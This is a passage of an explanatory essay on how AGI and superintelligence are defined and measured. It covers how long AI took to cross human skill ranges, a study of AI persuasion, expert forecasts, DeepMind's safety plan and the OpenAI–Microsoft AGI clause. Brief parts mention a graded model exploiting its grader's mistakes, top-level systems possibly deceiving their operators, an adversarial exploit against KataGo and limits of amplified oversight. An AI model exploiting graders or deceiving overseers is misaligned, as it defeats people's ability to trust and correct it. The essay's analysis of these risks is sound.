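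METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites evidence that people find it hard to answer staff surveys of this kind accurately. It also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it. So the absence of any work at AL5 is not a good reason to expect AI research to continue at its usual pace.

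Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then compared their progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to run a randomised trial of the benefits of extra capability and to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. Without these spending figures, outsiders can't estimate the strength of the feedback loop with much confidence.

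Forecasters disagree about how strong the loop will become. In August 2025, METR asked about the chance that the rate of growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark's prediction is about automation, so it could come true without the rate of progress tripling.

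If AI research speeds up, some abilities may improve much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then pass quickly through the human range in those fields while improving slowly at work that takes months to judge. Under a floor definition, the date of AGI might depend on the slower abilities, which the feedback loop would hardly affect.

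## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

AI has already gone from beginner to expert level at several tasks, so we can check how long it took. For each task, AI Impacts looked for the date when a machine first did about as well as a beginner and the date when one first matched or passed the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
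| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | About 21 years |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 (one trained person) | 3 years |

Chess has the best records because its players have Elo ratings, which run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any person has reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing with a 1957 program, which the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at around 800 without giving a source. It ends the crossing in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but a player can win one match without being stronger overall. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2005 as the year a program passed human level. Both papers use the same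 Swedish rating list.

The marks for the other games are less exact. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It could beat novices, and part of the evidence for its skill is that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it. The upper mark is a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew all six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when he withdrew because he had cancer.

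*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) bases its lower mark on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early Go programs seldom played in rated tournaments. Its upper mark is AlphaGo's victory in May 2017 over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relied on private conversations with people who write programs to play StarCraft, a strategy video game. They thought it had been possible for a program to beat a new player since the game came out in 1998. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa labels this level "superhuman" in a table, but the result shows only that AlphaStar played like a strong professional. The two dates also come from different games, because AlphaStar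 played the sequel, StarCraft II.

In the ImageNet test, the task is to name the main object in a photograph within five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the lower end of the human range on five untrained people, staff and friends, whose median error rate was 19%. It bases the upper end on the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images, with an error rate of 5.1%. The best program's error rate was 15.3% in 2012, already better than the untrained median, and 4.5% in 2015, better than the practised person's.

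AI can take a long time to cross even the last part of the human range. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that specialists diagnose from photographs. Johnson reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that specialists detected 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first automated system, in 1996, detected 88.4% of cases and cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, so it was close to expert level from the start. Google's system reached 97.5% and 93.4% in 2016. Johnson gives the time taken as "around ten years", but the two dates are twenty years apart.

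### Grace's case for a slow crossing

In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts used records like these to question the idea that AI would go from ordinary human ability to Einstein's in almost no time. She points out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players, and backgammon programs spent about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest exceptions were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

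She infers that general AI will also take some time to get from the level of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Combining many narrow skills wouldn't make the crossing much faster, because the skills pass through the human range at different times. If ten skills take 20 years each and start two years apart, the first enters the range in year 0 and the last leaves it in year 38.

A reader objected in the comments that the human range in chess is wide mainly because masters have practised for so long, so the gap between a beginner and a master is a poor measure of the gap between two people's general intelligence. The ImageNet result fits this objection, since hardly anyone has spent years learning to name ImageNet photographs and AI crossed that range in three years. But most jobs are more like chess. An AI has to match people with years of training to replace surgeons, so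 the wide range is the relevant one for a definition of AGI based on skilled adults.

AI may also have taken a long time to cross the human range because people put little effort into these problems. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, and the first Go program was part of a thesis.

Better hardware also helped chess programs improve. Grace says a program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles in power. If hardware doubled in power every two years, that would add 15 to 30 points a year. Programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, so better hardware could account for about 35% to 70% of the progress.

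Grace raises the possibility that AI built more like a human mind would benefit more from hardware. In a rough calculation, she takes the standard deviation of human brain size to be about 10%, which puts a brain twice the usual size about seven standard deviations above average. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one-third, which suggests that such a brain would be about two standard deviations more intelligent. She converts that to roughly 300 Elo points, but admits that the conversion is unjustified.

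At today's rate of investment, the computing power used to train leading models doubles a little more than twice a year. At that pace, a program that gained 30 to 60 points per doubling would need 16 to 32 years to climb the 2,100 points from beginner to champion, while one that gained 300 would need about three. This is only an illustration, because it treats computing power for training as if it were the hardware a chess program runs on, but it shows how AI could cross the human range quickly now even though chess programs crossed it slowly.

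### Crossing the range and pulling clear

The time AI takes to match the best human is distinct from the time it then takes to far surpass that person. In chess, both periods were long. Programs gained about 47 rating points a year between 2006 and 2020, when the best one reached 3558, so they pulled ahead of the best human at roughly the same speed as they had caught up. At that rate, they needed about eight years to build a 400-point lead over the human record, enough for an expected score of about 91%.

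AlphaGo pulled ahead of the best human players much faster than chess programs did. In October 2017, five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points, which took chess programs nearly eight years. A program's record against its own predecessor may exaggerate its progress against people, but even a much smaller gain would have been fast by the standards of chess.

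Both sides can therefore cite Go. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) says Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children, even with a heavy handicap in the programs' favor, to beating everyone. It also says they took six months to get from never having beaten a professional to "overwhelming world champion". Someone who wants to know how much warning society will get might use the first interval, provided someone was watching the weak programs. A professional Go player would probably have cared more about the second.

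AI progress may slow near the top of the human range partly because AI learns from human examples, and experts produce fewer of them than everyone else does. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* mentions that this could delay AGI. The shortage didn't hold back the October version of AlphaGo, which learned entirely by playing against itself. But it could be a much bigger problem for a system that writes business strategies, which can't check its results as quickly as a Go program can check who won a game.

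In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer showed that either side in draughts can force a draw from the starting position. Even the best program therefore can't beat a player who makes no mistakes, so programs can only improve at beating people who do make them.

The top of the human range can also rise. AI Impacts thinks the human chess record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because the best players learn from them.

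### Persuasion against expert debaters

Language models seem to have crossed some ranges of human skill faster than the older programs. By summer 2025, two systems based on them had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That standard is still within the human range, as dozens of school pupils win gold each year. Persuasion is a more informative case, because researchers have compared AI with people at several levels of skill.

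*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further AI moved them.

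| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching was another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so there is little sign yet that people can learn from AI here as they have in chess.

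Coached debaters were five points more persuasive than randomly chosen members of the public, and AI was four points more persuasive than the debaters. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to messages of roughly human length and speed. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI had been producing 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. AI's lead therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can supply, rather than from any deeper understanding of how to persuade people.

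In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations had lasted.

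The time AI took to cross this range is harder to estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which an AI debating system fell short of professional debaters, and a 2023 review that found AI about as persuasive as human communicators on average. Their first experiment began in October 2025. If the results are comparable, AI went from average human persuasiveness to outperforming elite debaters in a few years, but the earlier studies used different tasks and often much older systems.

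### What "superhuman" leaves open

A system can be superhuman under one set of rules and not under another. How well AlphaStar does against people depends on whether it may give commands faster than a human hand can. In persuasion, AI had a clear lead over people without limits on speed and length, but only tied with them under those limits. Neither set of rules is obviously right. An employer or a political campaign has no reason to slow its AI down, but someone who wants to know whether AI reasons better than people might have one.

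The claim also applies only to the opponents and conditions tested. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't study spoken or face-to-face persuasion, and they think experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the debaters in their study.

Results in medicine have also varied between systems. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The share of cases they detected (their sensitivity) ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. Google's 2016 result showed that a program could match specialists, but a hospital couldn't assume the program it bought would do as well.

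Even in Go, a program can be stronger than any person and still have a serious weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while making moves elsewhere, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. Another program, which amateurs could beat, had found the tactic by playing KataGo over and over in search of mistakes.

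A single rating can't describe KataGo's strength. Ratings rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will easily beat C. KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, but amateurs beat a program that beats KataGo. KataGo's normal play can fairly be called superhuman, but a person who relied on it against a determined opponent could be badly surprised.

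### How long experts expect between human level and superintelligence

Crossing times for single tasks don't show how long a general system would take to go from human level to superintelligence, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined human-level AI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI.

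The AI Impacts surveys start the clock later, when machines outdo human workers at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) describes the question as the probability that AI would be "vastly better than humans in all tasks" two years after that point. The surveys also ask about 30 years. Grace and colleagues give the median answers:

| Survey | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
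|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 10% | 60% |

A straight line between the two 2023 answers reaches 50% about 24 years after human level. Respondents' answers about what would happen after human level hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of human-level AI moved much closer.

The same surveys presented an argument that Good's feedback loop could, within five years, "cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", and asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median respondent chose the 41% to 60% range. Many of these researchers therefore took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, but very few thought vastly superhuman AI was likely within two years.

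These respondents may not be the people who know most about the newest systems. Portfolio reports that only 10% of those invited to the latest survey replied, and that the organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The Cybernews survey of October 2026 asked about both AGI and superintelligence. According to Playtech, 5.9% of respondents thought that AI well above the best human experts in a wide range of fields already existed, about a quarter of the share who thought AGI did.

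The researcher Tom Davidson expects a much shorter interval. As quoted in a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten (2023), he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. That final year starts at almost the same point as the 24-year interval in the AI Impacts surveys, so different definitions of human level can't explain much of the difference.

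## What changes when the definition includes superintelligence

Forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence assume a single scale of intelligence, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly doesn't think exists. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he describes intelligence as many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. If it were a single quantity, scientists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and they have no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking. Kelly therefore considers "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects future machines to be "extra-human", so unlike us that "above" and "below" hardly apply.

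Other critics object to using human intelligence as the benchmark. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" that can't serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they have. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and one other author, argues that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. The paper argues that he is bad at chess compared with an easily written program, and that we call him good because other people are worse.

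Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That seems right, but it is mostly an argument about the word "general". A definition of AGI can list the tasks people care about and ignore the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues' proposed replacement for AGI also keeps the human comparison, since it must be able to learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do.

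"Smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. A machine that did better than every person at every kind of thinking would be above human level however those kinds were weighted. The phrase is unclear only when a machine is better at some kinds and worse at others, and Kelly is right that such a mixture has no single level.

Kelly doubts that anyone will build a machine that wins at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialised ones. He points out that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at everything physical. He admits this forecast could be wrong. The trade-offs also matter less than they seem, because the machine would only have to beat people, not every specialised machine.

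### When abilities pass human level at different times

If human level is a separate threshold for each ability, an AI system can reach those thresholds years apart. The table shows a hypothetical system that does four kinds of work. Its rating in each rises by 100 points a year, on a scale like chess ratings, and the best human is rated 400 points above a typical skilled adult.

| Ability | Matches a skilled adult | Matches the best human | Lead over a skilled adult in 2040 |
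|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2030 | 2034 | 1,000 points |
| Translation | 2032 | 2036 | 800 points |
| Negotiation | 2035 | 2039 | 500 points |
| Managing long projects | 2040 | 2044 | 0 points |

If AGI means matching skilled adults at any one of the four, it arrives in 2030. If it means matching them at most of the four, it arrives in 2035, and if it means all four, in 2040. By 2040, the system has been better than the best human at mathematics for six years and has also passed the best translator and the best negotiator. The first system to meet the strictest definition is therefore already superhuman in most respects, even though the definition requires only human-level performance.

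The size of the lead depends on how far apart the dates are. If an ability improves at r points a year and reaches human level at time t, its lead when the last ability gets there at time T is

lead = r × (T − t)

If all four abilities had reached human level within six months of each other, the first AGI would have been at most 50 points above human level on any of them. Real abilities probably also affect each other. For instance, a better memory should help with long projects, which would bring some of the dates closer together.

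A band definition that required all four abilities to be in the human range at once would never apply to this system, because its mathematical ability rises above that range in 2034 and its negotiating ability doesn't reach it until 2035. A band definition has to use some overall level of ability, which requires the single scale that Kelly rejects.

The example also shows why AI could cross most human ranges slowly and still spend little time as AGI. If AGI and superintelligence both require all four abilities, the interval between them runs from 2040 to 2044, while the system crosses the human range in managing long projects. The other crossings could have taken decades without lengthening this interval. If AGI requires only most of the abilities, the interval begins in 2035 and lasts nine years.

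Real systems are similarly uneven. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains its abilities may matter for safety, because one that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it learned to reason well about ethics could be dangerous. Knowing when such a system met a strict definition of AGI would not help us determine when that danger began.

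### Measuring ability above the human range

Human percentiles can't measure progress once a system beats everyone. The best chess program of 2020 would have an expected score of about 98% against the program that passed the human record in 2006, yet both would be at the 100th percentile of human players.

Anyone can check the result of a chess game, but in other subjects people have to write the questions and grade the answers. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe how mathematics tests advanced in five years from primary-school arithmetic to research questions that take an expert days to solve. They expect a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm the answers, or tell whether a question is difficult or just ambiguous.

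A grading model trained on human judgements can apply the same standard to far more answers than people could read, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the standard still comes from people. The more developers rely on the grader, the more its biases matter, and the more the model being graded can gain by exploiting its mistakes.

Experts who can't find the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to use this for questions that cross several fields when each expert knows only one. Suppose every question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. Each wrong answer a model gives then has a one-in-three chance of being the excluded option, so a model that picks the excluded option on 10% of questions is probably wrong on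 about 30%. The estimate requires the experts to be right about what they exclude, and this version works only for multiple-choice questions.

#### Head-to-head ratings

Marro and colleagues instead have models test each other. One model writes a question along with its own answer, and the other models look for mistakes. If any of their criticisms holds up, the question is dropped. Otherwise, a second model answers it, and the first either accepts the answer or points to a specific error. A panel of other models then judges whether the error is real. If the panel isn't unanimous, people decide. Even for a 50-page proof, they only have to judge whether the disputed step follows from the one before.

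The results go into a formula related to the one for chess ratings:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β − θ)))

Here β is the strength of the model that answers and θ is the difficulty of the question. The model succeeds half the time when the two are equal, 73% of the time when its strength is one point above the difficulty, and 88% when it is two points above. Fitting the formula to the results gives an estimate of each question's difficulty, so nobody has to label the questions. The scale has no top as long as some model can write questions that others get wrong.

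The ratings are only relative. If we added ten points to every strength and every difficulty, the predictions would stay the same, so the ratings can't be used to measure how far a model is above people unless people compete too. An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong if all the models miss the same mistake. The method suits subjects where a mistake leaves evidence that someone can check quickly, such as a counterexample in mathematics or a failed test of a program. It is less suited to subjects like business strategy, where a bad decision may leave no such evidence for years.

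Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models in mathematics. The ratings were stable and agreed well with tests written by people. This agreement is encouraging, but they could check it only because human tests still worked for those models. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which is a better sign because the replacement simulates a wider gap between judge and contestant.

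#### Comparison with teams

If no individual can match a system, testers can compare it with a group. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat teams of experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks, and to keep getting better at improving itself. For each family, the margin is

m = average lead over the team ÷ standard error of that lead

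The paper suggests a minimum m of 2, which roughly corresponds to 95% confidence. The value of m measures how sure we are that the system is ahead, but not how far ahead it is. Suppose a system leads its human rivals by an average of 1 point out of 100, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 2 points and m is 0.5, so the system fails this part of the test. With 900 tasks, the standard error is a third of a point and m is 3, so the same system passes. If a definition of superintelligence requires that a system "greatly exceeds" human performance, it also needs to set a minimum lead.

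Genewein and colleagues do require a large lead, but nobody could run their comparison. Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years would take well over 100,000 years of expert labour for a single problem. They also consider a test that compares the system working alone with the same system helped by a large group of people. If the results are virtually identical, people no longer add anything. Researchers could try this on a small scale today. However, the human contribution can't fall below zero, so the test would show when a system had passed that point but not by how much.

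#### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if the proof is too long or too strange for any mathematician to follow. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If it accidentally includes an impossible assumption, any conclusion follows, and the proof assistant will accept the proof. Marro and colleagues argue more generally that formal tools help only if people understand how the tools behave and have specified the problem properly. Lean also doesn't distinguish important theorems from trivial ones, so a count of accepted proofs is a poor measure of ability. A proof of a problem that good mathematicians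 have worked on for decades is much better evidence, though it doesn't show whether the system can negotiate or manage a project.

### Dividing the space above human level

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, "but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

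A machine that worked a thousand times as fast as a person could do a working year of 2,000 hours in two hours. That speed would help much less in research that depends on experiments. Kelly objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and points out that no amount of thought will speed up a cell's metabolism. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, a collective is best at jobs that divide into parts, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

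A collective can also grow while the models in it stay the same. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. The trend may not last that long, but even half of it would make very large groups of today's models affordable.

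Researchers can test for speed superintelligence by timing a system, and for collective superintelligence by comparing it with teams of people. Quality superintelligence is the hardest of Bostrom's three kinds to establish. The evidence for it would be work that people couldn't do at any speed, but a very fast or very large system might produce the same work by trying far more possibilities. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write at roughly human length and speed, which suggests that its advantage was closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

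The difference also affects safeguards. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes keeping an AGI at or below the level of an average person by restricting its memory, clock speed or electricity. In effect, this would deliberately create a band in which AGI stays short of superintelligence. But the paper acknowledges that a machine limited this way could think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

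#### Aguirre's tiers

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments and companies should close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. He defines AGI as the combination of these three properties. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist isn't AGI, because it does only one thing. An adviser with expert knowledge of every field isn't AGI either if it can't act without a person. Aguirre wants developers to build tools like these instead.

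He accepts both of the objections to "human level", that people vary enormously and that intelligence has many dimensions. He still uses tiers, because he thinks they mark important thresholds in what AI does to society. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay, sets out four for general-purpose AI:

- Human-competitive AI performs a broad range of tasks at a typical human level. Aguirre's examples in early 2025 included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5.
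- Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at the level of human experts but has limited autonomy.
- Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help, and learns new skills efficiently.
- Superintelligence far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise.

The bottom tier has the familiar problem of an inconsistent reference group, because the chapter sets it at the level of a "typical professional" in one place and an average human in another. The tier for full AGI is much higher than most definitions of AGI require. Aguirre says no person has this kind of intelligence and compares it to that of a large group of top experts combined.

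The table applies four of the labels to a single hypothetical machine to show how much they differ. The machine works on its own, learns efficiently, and matches the best human expert at nearly every mental task but never does better. The AI Futures definition comes from Todd.

| Whose terms | Label for the machine |
|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Between AGI and ASI |
| Morris and colleagues | Exceptional AGI |
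| Aguirre | Full AGI |
| AI Futures | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI |

#### Where DeepMind's safety plan stops

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for Exceptional AGI, one level below superintelligence on Morris and colleagues' scale. They had to choose a level for practical reasons and left the new risks of superintelligence for later research, although they see nothing fundamental that would stop AI at human level.

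Their reason is that a superintelligence would have abilities nobody can yet describe, and safeguards are much easier to design when researchers know how an ability will arise. They think they can wait because AI has usually improved without large jumps, as long as computing power and research effort also grew gradually. If that continues, researchers should be able to foresee the next set of risks.

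However, gradual progress in this sense can still be fast. Shah and colleagues assume no limit on progress per calendar year, and they find it plausible that AI research will accelerate. The steps from Exceptional AGI to superintelligence could then be small but take only months in total. They propose using AI for safety research too, so that it keeps pace, but admit that nobody can predict whether automation will help safety research as much as capabilities research.

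The plan does cover some superhuman abilities. Shah and colleagues expect that a system may develop concepts that people can't easily understand without help, and they want to use AI to help people supervise it, which they call amplified oversight. One AI might point out the flaws in another's answer. They think this could work when the system is moderately more capable than its overseer, even if it would fail with a superintelligence. Their plan therefore depends on the gap in ability staying small enough for people, with help, to supervise the system.

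### One open-ended category or several

A single open-ended category makes safety rules harder to escape. If a rule covered AI "at human level" and officials read that as a range with an upper limit, a developer could escape the rule by making its system more powerful. An open-ended category also avoids the need to rename a system each time it improves, or to argue about exactly when AGI became superintelligence. Those arguments could be long because the available tests are weakest around that transition.

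The case for separate categories is that different levels need different tests and carry different risks. Morris and colleagues, for example, worry that a system at the top levels of their scale might deceive the people who run it. A single label for every level would give a regulator very little guidance on which precautions to take.

Genewein and colleagues give another reason to use more than one marker. They think society may face a series of upheavals if AI keeps improving after it reaches human level. A single date for AGI would mark only one of them.

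Most of the conflict disappears if the categories overlap. AGI can have a minimum capability level and superintelligence a higher one, with no maximum for either. The safeguards for AGI then still apply to a superintelligence, and stricter ones begin at the higher minimum. This seems better than either a single category or a set of bands, but someone still has to prepare for the higher minimum in advance and detect when a system reaches it.

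Including superintelligence in the definition also doesn't solve the problem of uneven abilities. In the invented example, a government that waited for a system to match skilled adults at all four kinds of work would have done nothing until 2040, six years after the system matched the best mathematician. Shah and colleagues write that different abilities make different severe harms possible, so they can't name one level at which the risks begin. They use Exceptional AGI only as an illustration.

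### Superintelligence as a company's goal

Meta has made superintelligence its stated goal. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved the company's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, he wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and described the company's vision as "personal superintelligence for everyone". A month later, in a public note that VentureBeat reproduced, he wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was now in sight.

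Using the word "superintelligence" lets a company skip the argument about whether it has built AGI, but it doesn't make the target clearer. Fortune (2025) called superintelligence "a vague term" in its report on the announcement. A personal assistant could be very useful to its owner, and better than any person at many things, and still fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

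## A contract that depended on AGI: OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made AGI a legal trigger that would have reduced what Microsoft got for an investment that grew to more than $13 billion. It is the only large contract known to have worked this way. Meta, by contrast, can call superintelligence its goal without having to show that it has built it.

### The Charter's definition as a legal test

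The definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is clear enough for a statement of purpose, but the parties to a contract need to be able to determine whether AGI has been achieved on a particular date.

One problem is that "most" could be measured by wages or by number of workers. Suppose an economy has 60 builders and carers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $70,000. An AI that outperforms people at all the office work, and at nothing else, outperforms them at 61% of the work measured by wages but only 40% measured by workers, so it is AGI only if we count wages.

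The value of work also changes once machines can do it. If the AI does the office work for almost nothing, employers stop paying $70,000 for it, and builders and carers soon earn nearly all the wages. The AI then outperforms people at most of the valuable work if that work is valued at the old wages, but at hardly any of it if the new wages are used. A contract would have to specify which year's prices count, which the Charter doesn't do.

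"Outperform" could mean what a system can do or what it already does in real jobs. Morris and colleagues worried that the Charter implied actual deployment, but in a court filing OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". The ability reading also makes more sense in a licence that excludes AGI. If a system counted as AGI only after it had taken over most work, Microsoft could have sold it until then, and the exclusion would have started too late to matter.

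Small changes in wording move the threshold. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, paraphrased OpenAI's definition as AI that does "cognitive tasks" as well as a person or better. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work and requires AI to outperform people, so a system could meet Nolan's version years before it met the Charter's. OpenAI has also described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

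The Charter has its own trigger. If a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This trigger depends on a forecast as well as a definition of AGI, but it would take effect before AGI existed, which is an advantage if AI might pass human level quickly.

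### The 2019 licence

The contract's AGI terms changed several times. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a note in The Verge, reported that the 36-page 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The public knows the later versions only from press reports and the companies' summaries.

| Terms | Who decided | Test for AGI | What AGI would have ended | Basis |
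|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Nearly the Charter's wording | Microsoft's rights to new models, from the first AGI onwards | Published contract, OpenAI's statements |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board | The ability to earn investors about $100 billion, added to similar wording | The same, though reports conflict | Press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | Exclusivity, access to research methods, revenue sharing | Companies' summary |
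| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing | Companies' summary, press reports |

When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in it, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company, so it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

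In the same announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. That is a much higher bar than the Charter's, which is outperforming people at most jobs. The contract used the Charter's definition but changed "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". Read literally, this made the contract stricter than the Charter, because a collection of specialised programs might outperform people at most work even if no single program did.

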